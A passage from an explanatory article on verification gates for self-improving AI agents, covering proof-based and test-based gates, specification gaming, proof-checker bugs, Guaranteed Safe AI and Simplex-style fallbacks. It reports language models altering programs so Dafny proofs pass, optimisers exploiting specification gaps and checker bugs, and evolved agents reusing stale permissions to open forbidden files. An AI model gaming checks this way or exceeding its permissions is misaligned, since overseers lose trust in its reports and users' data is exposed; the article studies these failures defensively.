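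Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the interaction has a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, and the gate can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly. Their method requires checking every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories. Most developers could check only a sample of them, which would reintroduce statistical error.

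The paper comes with a Lean formalisation of Theorems 1–3, which makes a logical error in them less likely. But the proofs are short and use classical tools, and Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical technique. Their contribution is the model, and Lean cannot check how well it describes a real AI system.

### Accepting only proved improvements

Each guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements:

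1. A program can go through all possible texts, check which ones are valid proofs, and so list every update the gate could ever accept.
2. No program can list every real improvement. To confirm that q is better than p, it would have to confirm that p never outputs 1, and p may fail by running forever. A program that could confirm every such case would solve the halting problem.
3. The gate therefore misses some improvements. If it missed only a finite number, someone could add them to the list in step 1 and complete it, which step 2 rules out.

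The difficulty in this argument comes from incumbents whose failure nobody can prove. If the incumbent clearly outputs 0, the record of a run that ends with output 1 is a simple proof of any real improvement.

With a safety property, the new version is harder to verify, because the proof has to cover everything it might do. Suppose some payment code stays within the budget unless it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so the gate has to reject the code even though it is probably safe.

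Nobody needs payment code like this, and a gate can reject infinitely many improvements without rejecting many useful ones. In practice, a gate probably rejects more useful improvements because nobody finds proofs for ordinary updates in time, or because it is often unclear what to prove about changes to weights.

### What caution costs under competition

Suppose two developers each receive 100 real improvements, and each improvement makes their system 1% better. The developer that accepts them all ends up with a system 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70, times as good. The other accepts only the 20 it can prove are improvements, so its system becomes 1.22 times as good, and it falls far behind without making a mistake. The first developer will also accept some bad updates, but these won't reduce its lead on benchmarks that don't measure the damage.

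Developers already build self-improving systems that don't require proofs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes open-ended systems that improve on benchmarks "without proof obligations". *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of replacing proof with benchmarks. That system more than doubled its SWE-bench score, and no system that requires proofs seems to have achieved a comparable result.

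The integral-solving experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much improvement a gate can miss by being too cautious. Rejecting every change left the success rate at its starting value of 47.2%, almost 29 points below the result of the quick check on eight tasks, even though most runs with that check accepted at least one harmful change. The error-budget gate finished about two points above the quick check, so in this experiment its caution required extra evaluations but did not reduce performance.

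Strict gates can also miss small gains. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated settings, a test with a 5% error limit had a 28.7% chance of accepting an update with a real gain of 0.10. Under the error budget, the tenth test had a 4.6% chance. No test at that error level could have exceeded 14.6% with the same maximum of 512 observations. A company would have to collect more evidence or give up most gains of this size.

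A developer can reduce these drawbacks by requiring a proof only that the new version stays within the budget, and using benchmarks to judge whether it is better. Many useful updates wouldn't touch the payment code, so the old proof would need little or no change. This gate might accept a useless update, but not one that overspends, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

### Predicting safety before a change

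In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks about safety instead of improvement, specifically whether an algorithm can tell in advance if an agent that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. The paper is a preprint from June 2026. Neither it nor the paper by Moser and colleagues mentions peer review.

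Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The main theorem is that, for certain rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict the next step for an agent that is already safe, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

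This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and self-modification removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we can always correctly predict that it will become unsafe. The question in the theorem is undecidable only because no algorithm can determine which programs are safe to begin with.

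The conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose that for each number n there is a safe program that answers n to every input. Its successor first runs program number n from a list of all programs, and answers its own input only if that program finishes. Predicting whether each successor is safe would solve the halting problem, even though every current program is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about tests is simpler and does not have this problem. Suppose round t tests every input from 0 to t. A version that behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all larger ones gets a perfect score. If each new version extends the correct behaviour by one input, the system passes every round and is never safe. Its failures lie outside the test set, much as the losses in Moser and colleagues' chain lie beyond the time limit.

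Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the impossibility may not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some capacity to improve. This exception matters to designers because the system can still change its behaviour. A payment agent, for example, could keep changing which suppliers it chooses and how it compares prices. Every version would stay within the budget if none of the permitted changes could alter or bypass the payment gate.

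## How can every proof be valid and the system still be unsafe?

A payment agent can stay within its budget of 100 through every update and still cause serious losses. A proof shows only that a formal statement follows from certain assumptions, so a gate that relies on proofs can fail in three ways:

- The specification omits something important. The budget rule limits how much the agent pays but not whom, so the agent could send all 100 to a fraudster.
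- The model of the world is wrong. The proof assumes that the bank carries out each payment once, but the bank's software repeats a payment after a network fault.
- The software or hardware behind the proof is faulty. A bug in the checker lets it accept a supposed proof that 110 ≤ 100.

The trusted base includes all three, but they need different remedies. For example, a better proof checker would not stop the payment to the fraudster.

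### Specifications that are too weak

Consider a sorting routine whose specification and code take one line each:

postcondition: b is in ascending order
code: b := [ ]

Suppose the only postcondition for a sorting routine is that its output, b, is in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. If we also require b to contain every item in the original list, the routine could still return [1, 3] when given [3, 1, 3]. The usual solution is to require that each item occur exactly as often in b as in the original. Even this specification doesn't limit how long sorting may take or forbid the routine from sending a copy of the list to someone else.

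A weak postcondition accepts some wrong results, and a vacuous specification accepts any program. For example, no payment can meet the precondition "amount < 0 and amount > 0", so every statement about what happens after such a payment is trivially true. Writing deliberately wrong code and checking whether it passes verification can reveal both problems.

Language models often write specifications that are too weak or too strict. In 2025 Zhe Ye and colleagues published Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote a specification that excluded wrong results and allowed right ones on only about half of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but these were short programs with clear goals, unlike a typical agent update.

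### Changing the program to fit the proof

A model can also get past a verifier without proving what people asked it to prove. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes guardrails against three such shortcuts in Dafny: adding an unproved assumption, turning off the check that the program finishes, and deleting assertions from the tests. If the added assumption is false, Dafny can prove anything from it.

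Another shortcut is to change the program. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, asked models to add the invariants that Dafny needs to verify a program. In one example, the program sets b to a + 1, then loops while b is less than n. The model proposed the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n. This is false at the start if a equals n, because b is then n + 1. The model changed the first line to set b to a, which removes the problem, but any proof is then about a different program.

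The DafnyPro paper says that such changes had inflated earlier benchmark scores, without giving a rate. Banerjee and colleagues cite it in their paper on SEVerA, the system that builds verified agents, and measured how often this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are their results on DafnyBench, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Method | Broke the rule against changing the program | Passed Dafny | Passed with program unchanged | Passed only with a changed program |
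|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 10.3% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.4% |
| DafnyBench's own method | 8.2% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 7.9% | 84.8% | 79.2% | 5.6% |
| SEVerA | 0% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0% |

Without constraints, SEVerA broke the rule less often than the model alone, but more than twice as many changed programs passed. This may be because SEVerA searches for agents with high verification rates, and changing a program can raise that rate. The evidence for this is limited, because the gap was much smaller on the other benchmark, HumanEvalDafny (4.1% against 3.1%). The experiment also doesn't show that any model intended to deceive, since a search that rewards passing proofs will favour changed programs regardless of intent.

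DafnyPro fixes this by removing the added annotations with Dafny's own parser and requiring the remaining code to match the original exactly. This also exposed faults in DafnyBench, where 70 of the 782 programs did not compile because a cruder tool had damaged them while removing annotations.

A new tool has no original program to use in this comparison, so someone outside the loop has to write the tool's specification, or at least review it before the agent can use the tool.

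### When the specification becomes a target

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, David Dalrymple expects feedback from a trusted proof checker to be much harder for an AI system to exploit than feedback from tests. That advantage doesn't help when the specification itself allows something harmful.

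Suppose the specification limits what the agent pays but does not mention buying on credit, and 1% of the updates that pass the gate let the agent buy on credit. An update picked at random would then have a 1% chance of doing so. Now suppose the proposer generates 500 independent updates that pass, and keeps the one that fills the most orders. The chance that at least one of the 500 uses credit is

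1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

Credit lets an agent fill more orders, so an update that uses it will probably be selected. The counter never exceeds 100 and every proof is valid, but the company owes money it never agreed to spend.

The specification is therefore a proxy for what the company wants, like the training objectives that Maier and colleagues discuss. A gate has an advantage over those objectives because strong optimisation can't break the rules it enforces and can only exploit what they allow. Once someone notices the problem with credit and adds a rule against it, no later update can exploit it as long as the gate works. But the proposer may find the next omission before any person does, and this becomes more likely the more updates it tries.

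### A correct argument about the wrong rocket

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and stored a number related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left out a check for larger values because the number could not get that high on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance system shut down.

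Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, blames the accident on mistakes by the people who ran the verification. The cause seems better described as a false assumption about the world, since the engineers' argument was correct for the rocket they had in mind. Bukatin does list such assumptions among the reasons why proofs are not enough, along with defective provers and inconsistent logic. He concludes that self-modifying systems also need tests, run-time checks and gradual changes. For example, a new component could run slowly at first, or on only a few copies of the system, so that the rest have time to react if it fails.

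### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) presents the most ambitious plan for proofs about the physical world, which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's output would affect the world. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the output satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

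Suppose an AI system controls a factory heater, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 50 degrees. According to the world model, setting 3 leads to a temperature between 40 and 48, so the verifier accepts it. Setting 4 leads to a temperature between 45 and 53, so the verifier rejects it, even if the real temperature would usually stay below 50.

The world model can predict a range of temperatures instead of an exact one, as long as the range always includes the true value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls this a sound overapproximation.

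The guarantee can also be a probability. The same defence describes three strengths. The strongest is a proof that something never happens, such as two parts of a machine running at once. The next is a proved limit on a probability, for example that the temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. The weakest is an estimate that is certain to approach a correct limit with enough computation, although nobody may know how close it is at any given time.

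### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal guarantees will not cover the most serious AI threats in the near term. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no complete set of rules for the physical world is available in a form a prover could use.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not crash the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk of failure to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

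Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body. A multi-year project at Google mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes.

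The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI replies that a model can leave out most of this detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but that is not a guarantee, and the defence acknowledges that there was no certified limit on the simplification's error.

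Ranges can also make a gate too strict. If the heater's model can predict the temperature only to within 30 degrees, the verifier may have to reject every useful setting. The problem is more extreme for a chatbot, because any sound model of its readers must allow that someone might quote a true answer out of context to mislead others. A gate that required proof that an answer could never contribute to harm would therefore have to block every answer. It could instead limit the probability of harm, but then someone would have to work out how likely millions of different readers are to misuse an answer.

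Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because its developers still have to convince others that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to study specific threats directly. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

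### Can better design answer the objections?

A reader's comment published with Dickson's essay objects that he makes the task sound harder than it is. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The synthesiser could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which a program can do exactly.

This reply works for the pathogens on the list, but a new pathogen would pass the check. Narrowing the claim removes the need to model the human body, but it also means the specification covers less. Dickson also quotes a broader aim from Dalrymple and colleagues, to keep the risk of harmful uses below a set limit. A list cannot guarantee that, because the risk also depends on sequences nobody has studied.

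One advocate of provably safe systems replied to Dickson that developers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Physics and engineering already have formal models of many materials and machines, and better AI should make the proofs easy to produce. When another reader asked whether this would mean proving that a human-like mind always acts safely, the advocate said the priority was the narrower goal of securing infrastructure against attack, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets.

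A proof can cover every message that an attacker might send to a program, because the program's code determines how it responds. It is far harder to prove that the program will never harm anyone else's systems, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote server. A proof that this can't happen would need a model of that server, including the bug.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects AI to get better at finding proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon build accurate models of physics or biology. He notes that human experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, and thinks an expert-level system would only add more of the same work. This argument may underestimate what many fast copies of an expert could do, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments to supply the missing data.

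If the world model is wrong, a monitor can sometimes limit the damage. It compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a simple backup controller if they differ. In a version called the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps at a time, that the backup controller could still return the system to safety, rather than prove that the main controller will always be safe. This works for a heater, which warms up slowly enough for a backup to turn it off. It is less useful for a payment to a fraudster or the release of a pathogen, because no backup controller can reverse either one by the time anyone notices the error.

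### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

ARIA began funding work on this approach in mid-2024, under Dalrymple's direction. The programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Both aims have changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's planned funding for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) reports that £18 million intended for that work has moved to tools for writing and checking formal models. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making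 society more resilient.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy networks, medical devices and scientific models, either before the programme ends in late 2027 or afterwards.

This partly supports both sides of the argument with Dickson. AI has improved quickly at the skills needed for proofs, as both sides expected, while the programme has started with software, where accurate models are easiest to build. Ammann also leaves open how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Dickson, who raised this problem, had argued that it would require continuous physical inspections, and that the user of an online chatbot would have no way to check.

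As AI does more of the proof work, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to review both. For example, before anyone relies on a specification, a tool could show a reviewer surprising behaviour that the specification permits, such as a purchase on credit.

### Where the bugs in verified software were

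Tests of verified programs show how often the remaining assumptions fail. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and checks whether different compilers give different results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. They also tested CompCert, a verified compiler.

Csmith found errors in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the C code and was not verified at the time. Another arose because the formal model of a processor left out the maximum size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert then produced instructions that the processor could not represent, although the next program in the chain caught them. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translation in its verified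 middle stages. They did find bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2017 with three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified parts to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. They found no errors in the communication protocols that the proofs covered.

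Both studies suggest that the proofs worked well within their limits, and that testers should focus on the boundaries of what was proved. For the payment agent, that boundary is the code that sends requests to the bank and interprets the replies. A self-improving agent may often change this code because it needs to connect to new tools.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Proof checkers also contain bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant now called Rocq. Such a bug can let the checker accept a proof of a false statement, and one proof like that could be enough to approve any update.

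Human mathematicians rarely run into these bugs by accident, because they usually involve unusual combinations of features. A proposer that tries millions of proofs and keeps those that pass is more likely to find one. It can exploit the bug without detecting that the checker is faulty, because a proof that relies on the bug passes like any other.

A second checker helps if different people wrote it from scratch, because it is then unlikely to share the first one's bugs. The checker should also be small enough for people to inspect. Dafny is harder to trust in this respect than Lean or Coq, because it relies on a large automated solver instead of a small kernel. The proposer should not be able to change the checker without a proof of the kind Milawa requires.

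### Which properties can people specify today?

Some useful properties have short, exact definitions. Memory safety, for example, means roughly that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. Other properties have no such definition, and a formal rule can cover only part of them.

| Property | What a rule can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The user, the file and the kind of access | What a permitted user does with the file |
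| Spending limit | The amount and the total so far | Whether the purchase is sensible |
| Memory safety | The addresses a program reads and writes | Whether the program gives the right answer |
| Honesty | Whether a quotation matches its source | Whether the system believes what it writes |
| Harm | Whether an action is on a forbidden list | How the action will affect people |
| Intent | The actions and stated reasons | Why the system chose the action |

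The gate has all the facts it needs to check rules about access rights, spending limits and memory safety, but rules about honesty, harm and intent depend on facts it lacks, which are in other people's minds or in model weights that nobody can fully interpret. No list of forbidden actions would define harm, though a longer list would catch more harmful actions.

Enforcing only the properties that people can specify is still worthwhile. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme that used verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a helicopter. Dickson also supports this use of verification, and expects AI systems to run power plants and water treatment works, where an ordinary software bug could be dangerous.

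These guarantees are most useful when the worst damage has to pass through a channel that the gate controls, such as a bank account or a network connection. But a verified limit of 100 provides no protection if the agent misleads its owner into raising it to 1,000.

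## What happens after a gate rejects an update or the rules change?

When a gate rejects an update, the current version usually keeps running. That version may be unsafe, either because the gate missed an error earlier or because the rules have changed since it passed.

### A testbed for permissions

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied both cases with small programs that act on a user's behalf. The programs read data, write files, use approved tools or act on a user's consent, and their permissions change while they run. For example, the user may withdraw consent between two requests.

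In each generation, a language model with fixed weights revises one program, called the parent, to produce two candidates. The gate tests both candidates and the incumbent, and the system picks the next incumbent from those that pass, typically the one that needs the least compute to run.

The simulated environment determines what is permitted at every moment and keeps its own record of each action. A program therefore can't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. It also can't get full marks by refusing everything, because full marks require completing the permitted work. Zhang and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a record that a program passed a set of tests, not a proof.

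### A cached permission

Suppose the original program asks a permission service before every action. Each check costs 12 units and each action costs 1, so ten actions cost 130. A model that has instructions to cut costs changes the program to store the service's first answer. The new program reuses this answer as long as the version number of the user's access token stays the same. Looking up the version number costs 1, so ten actions now cost

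12 + 10 × (1 + 1) = 32

Every change in permission also changes the version number, so the program is safe, and it passes every test.

The service then adds delegated permissions. Ana can now give Ben access to her files, and the agent works for Ben. If Ana loses her own access, Ben's permission ends too, but the version number of his token doesn't change. The new program keeps using the stored answer and opens files that Ben is no longer allowed to see. The original program still works correctly because it queries the service every time.

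A proof could have become outdated in the same way, because it would have assumed that every permission change also changes the version number. That was true until the service changed. The specification was adequate when the program passed, unlike one that is incomplete from the start.

Zhang and colleagues had three models optimise programs for four generations, in 24 histories each, then introduced a new kind of permission. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were safe but often failed to complete permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did all 72 originals. Stronger models may find more shortcuts of this kind, but not as a general rule. In a separate test with Casbin, a real permission engine, the difference between GPT and Sonnet was reversed.

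The unsafe programs were easy to repair. Models that kept editing the current program with the new tests soon fixed it, but the failures lasted much longer in systems that chose programs from an archive.

### When old scores decide what runs

An unsafe program can stay at the top of an archive if the rules change but the archive keeps its old scores. Zhang and colleagues ran their permission tasks with parts of two existing systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept unsafe programs running through all 100 edits, although every affected archive contained a correct program.

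In one history, the program from edit 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. Correct programs appeared at edits 9 and 13, yet the system was still choosing the program from edit 3 at edit 100. When the researchers instead updated the scores at edit 20, the system switched to the program from edit 13 before the model had written any new code.

A system can re-check the program it runs, the parent it edits, or both. The table compares these options over the 72 histories from the first experiment, rerun with an archive. The independent tests combined events in ways the original tests did not.

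| Check on the parent | Check on the program that runs | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| New tests | Old results | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Old results | New tests | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Re-checking only the parent made no difference, because the system continued to run the same unsafe programs. Re-checking the programs the system runs removed every failure on the original tests, even when the parent was unsafe, but increased the number of tests per history by 23%.

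In the 48 archive histories, updating the scores reduced the number of programs that were unsafe on the independent tests from 25 to 3 and raised the number that were fully correct from 6 to 43. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated answer for request B look current. The original tests had not caught this error.

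Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which version of the rules each test result refers to. A change in the rules would then mark every older certificate as out of date, including the incumbent's.

### Rejecting an update and stopping unsafe behaviour

An unsafe program can also keep running when the rules haven't changed and the gate has already detected the failure. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two repairs for the same 42 failed programs. In six cases with GPT and eight with Sonnet, the gate rejected both repairs as well as the incumbent program. Keeping the incumbent restored safety in none of these cases, while falling back to the original program restored it in all of them.

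The 0% follows from the rule, which leaves a program running after it has failed its tests. A follow-up with 198 related histories is more informative because it shows how long this can last. The full set of tests caught every remaining unsafe program, but the rule kept such programs running for a total of 346 generations. Qwen3 Coder's histories accounted for 345 of these, so better models may make the problem much rarer. All 346 came from nine starting points.

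The choice of parent affects how quickly models repair a failed program. The three models that had produced the 42 failed programs tried to repair them. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT repaired all 42 either way, and Sonnet missed at most one. A system can edit the original while running a different version.

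In one case, the failed program checked what the user had agreed to, how many uses remained and when the consent expired, but not whether the user had withdrawn consent. The test contained two requests before the withdrawal and two after, and the program carried out all four. The repair added one comparison, and the new program carried out only the first two. The cost of this test rose from 16 units to 50 because the failed program had skipped checks it needed.

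### What should run when everything fails?

The system needs a rule for what to run when no candidate passes. Zhang and colleagues compare four:

| Rule | What runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The incumbent | It has just failed the tests |
| Restore the original | The first version | It loses every improvement and may break new rules |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | There may be none, and the tests may miss errors |
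| Pause | Nothing | No work gets done, and stopping may be dangerous |

A rollback is reliable only if the system retests the old version. Zhang and colleagues looked at the last program in each of the 72 histories that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes.

In another experiment, a new rule required a receipt, which invalidated every earlier program, including the original. The model produced a correct program within one generation in 23 of 24 histories and took two in the other. During that extra generation, the system ran an unsafe program under the keep rule and nothing under the pause rule.

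A rollback should also restore only the code, not the agent's old records. If it restored an old spending counter, a payment agent could overspend, just as it could if a new version started counting from 0.

Programs still improved under strict rules. The main study followed 288 histories for 12 generations. With light testing at first and the keep rule, the final programs used 60.9% fewer resources to run than the originals, but only 193 were fully correct. With validated rollback, all 288 were fully correct and the reduction was 43.5%. Running the full tests from the start gave a 43.4% reduction, also with no errors. Some of the larger reduction was not a real gain, because it came from programs that skipped necessary checks or permitted work.

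These figures leave out the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing would cost more than it saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with validated rollback, including testing, was about 35% below the original's.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a guard that blocked unauthorised actions as they happened, like a gate on tool calls. It blocked every unauthorised action, but only 253 of the 288 final programs were fully correct, because a guard can't make a program do permitted work that the program no longer does.

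The testbed has a correct original program, correct tests and a clear definition of permission, but few real agents have all three. In a further test on simulated airline and retail conversations, the researchers found no evidence that agents proposed more unauthorised actions as they evolved. The experiments show how failures can persist, but not how often this happens in real systems.

### A backup controller

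Control engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because shutting down a factory to update its software is expensive. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers replace software while the factory is running, even if the new software contains errors. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

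In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that we have verified. The fast program goes first, but it can only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete them. If it finishes on time and the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

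A command to a machine is harder to check because its effects come later. The monitor therefore tests whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states where this is possible "recoverable". It also describes a common way to decide when to switch to the backup, which leaves a margin for how far the machine can move before the next check.

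Suppose a heater must stay below 50 degrees. After the backup turns it off, the temperature can rise by another 4 degrees, so the backup has to take over before 46. The monitor checks once a minute, and the temperature can rise by 2 degrees between checks, so the monitor should switch to the backup at 44 degrees. If it switched at 49, the heater could reach 53 degrees even if the backup worked correctly.

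The Boeing 777 uses this approach, according to Sha. Its main flight controller is complex, while its second controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the 747 and had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the plane within the conditions that the second can handle.

Simplex also introduces new software in stages. At first the new program receives live data, but its output has no effect. Once the output has settled, the new program takes over from the old one. If engineers replace several programs together and one replacement fails, the system can return to the old programs. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the approach with a controller that balanced a pendulum upright. They invited the audience to insert any bugs into the controller's software, and report that the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

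### Does the backup need to be verified in advance?

Restoring the original program is similar to switching to a verified backup, while validated rollback checks the backup when it is needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes both approaches in engineering. Some designs rely on extensively verifying the backup and the monitor. Others make no assumption about the backup, because the system can always return to the latest course of action it has calculated to be safe.

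*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Software agents are harder to protect in this way. A proof about a heater's backup stays valid for as long as the equipment does because the physics stays the same, but a permission service can change overnight. A monitor can measure how close the temperature is to 50 degrees, but nobody has a similar measure of how close an email conversation is to fraud. Even in engineering, the checks are only as good as the models behind them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that inaccurate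 certificates weaken the guarantee, while restrictive ones make the system switch to the backup more often than necessary. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, which fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures rather than broken hardware.

### When stopping is dangerous

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that in systems that use deep learning, the backup often just stops the machine. Stopping is fine for a heater but not for a plane in the air. Sha and colleagues provide a backup controller for systems that are not fail-safe, meaning those that can cause damage when they fail.

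The backup can be less capable than the main system. Sha and colleagues give the example of an oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive. An agent's backup could handle only the few tasks that can't wait.

Stopping software can also be dangerous, especially halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is replacing the password for a hospital's database. It deletes the old password, and the gate halts it before it can set up the new one, so the staff lose access to patients' records. The agent should set up the new password before deleting the old one, so that a halt between those steps does no harm. In general, a gate should let an agent start a risky task only if the agent or its backup can always reach a point where it is safe to stop. A Simplex monitor checks the same condition.

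The backup also has to be available when needed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the monitor run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove the protection. A self-improving agent could cause the same problem by editing the code that restores old versions. That code should be kept where the agent can't access it, ideally on a separate machine.

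### If the loop can change the gate

Pu and colleagues warn that changes to how a system improves itself can invalidate earlier verification. A new gate may check a different invariant, which nobody has shown that the current version satisfies.

Suppose a company lowers the payment agent's limit from 100 to 50 after the agent has spent 80. The agent now violates the new invariant without making another payment. A proof that its code never takes the total from below 50 to above 50 doesn't help, because the total is already too high. If the company instead raises the limit to 200, the new invariant holds, but anyone who relied on a maximum loss of 100 has lost that protection.

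After a change to the gate, someone therefore has to establish three things again:

- The incumbent and its current state satisfy the new rules.
- The new gate accepts only updates that preserve them.
- Any older version that might serve as a fallback satisfies them too.

The simplest policy is to keep the gate fixed, so that the proposer can't weaken it. But a fixed gate can become outdated, like the tests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which would have kept approving cached permissions after the service changed. The original program avoided this by querying the service each time. Similarly, a gate can look up the current spending limit instead of storing a copy, as long as the agent can't change the limit. This works when the limit's value changes, but a new kind of rule still requires a new gate.

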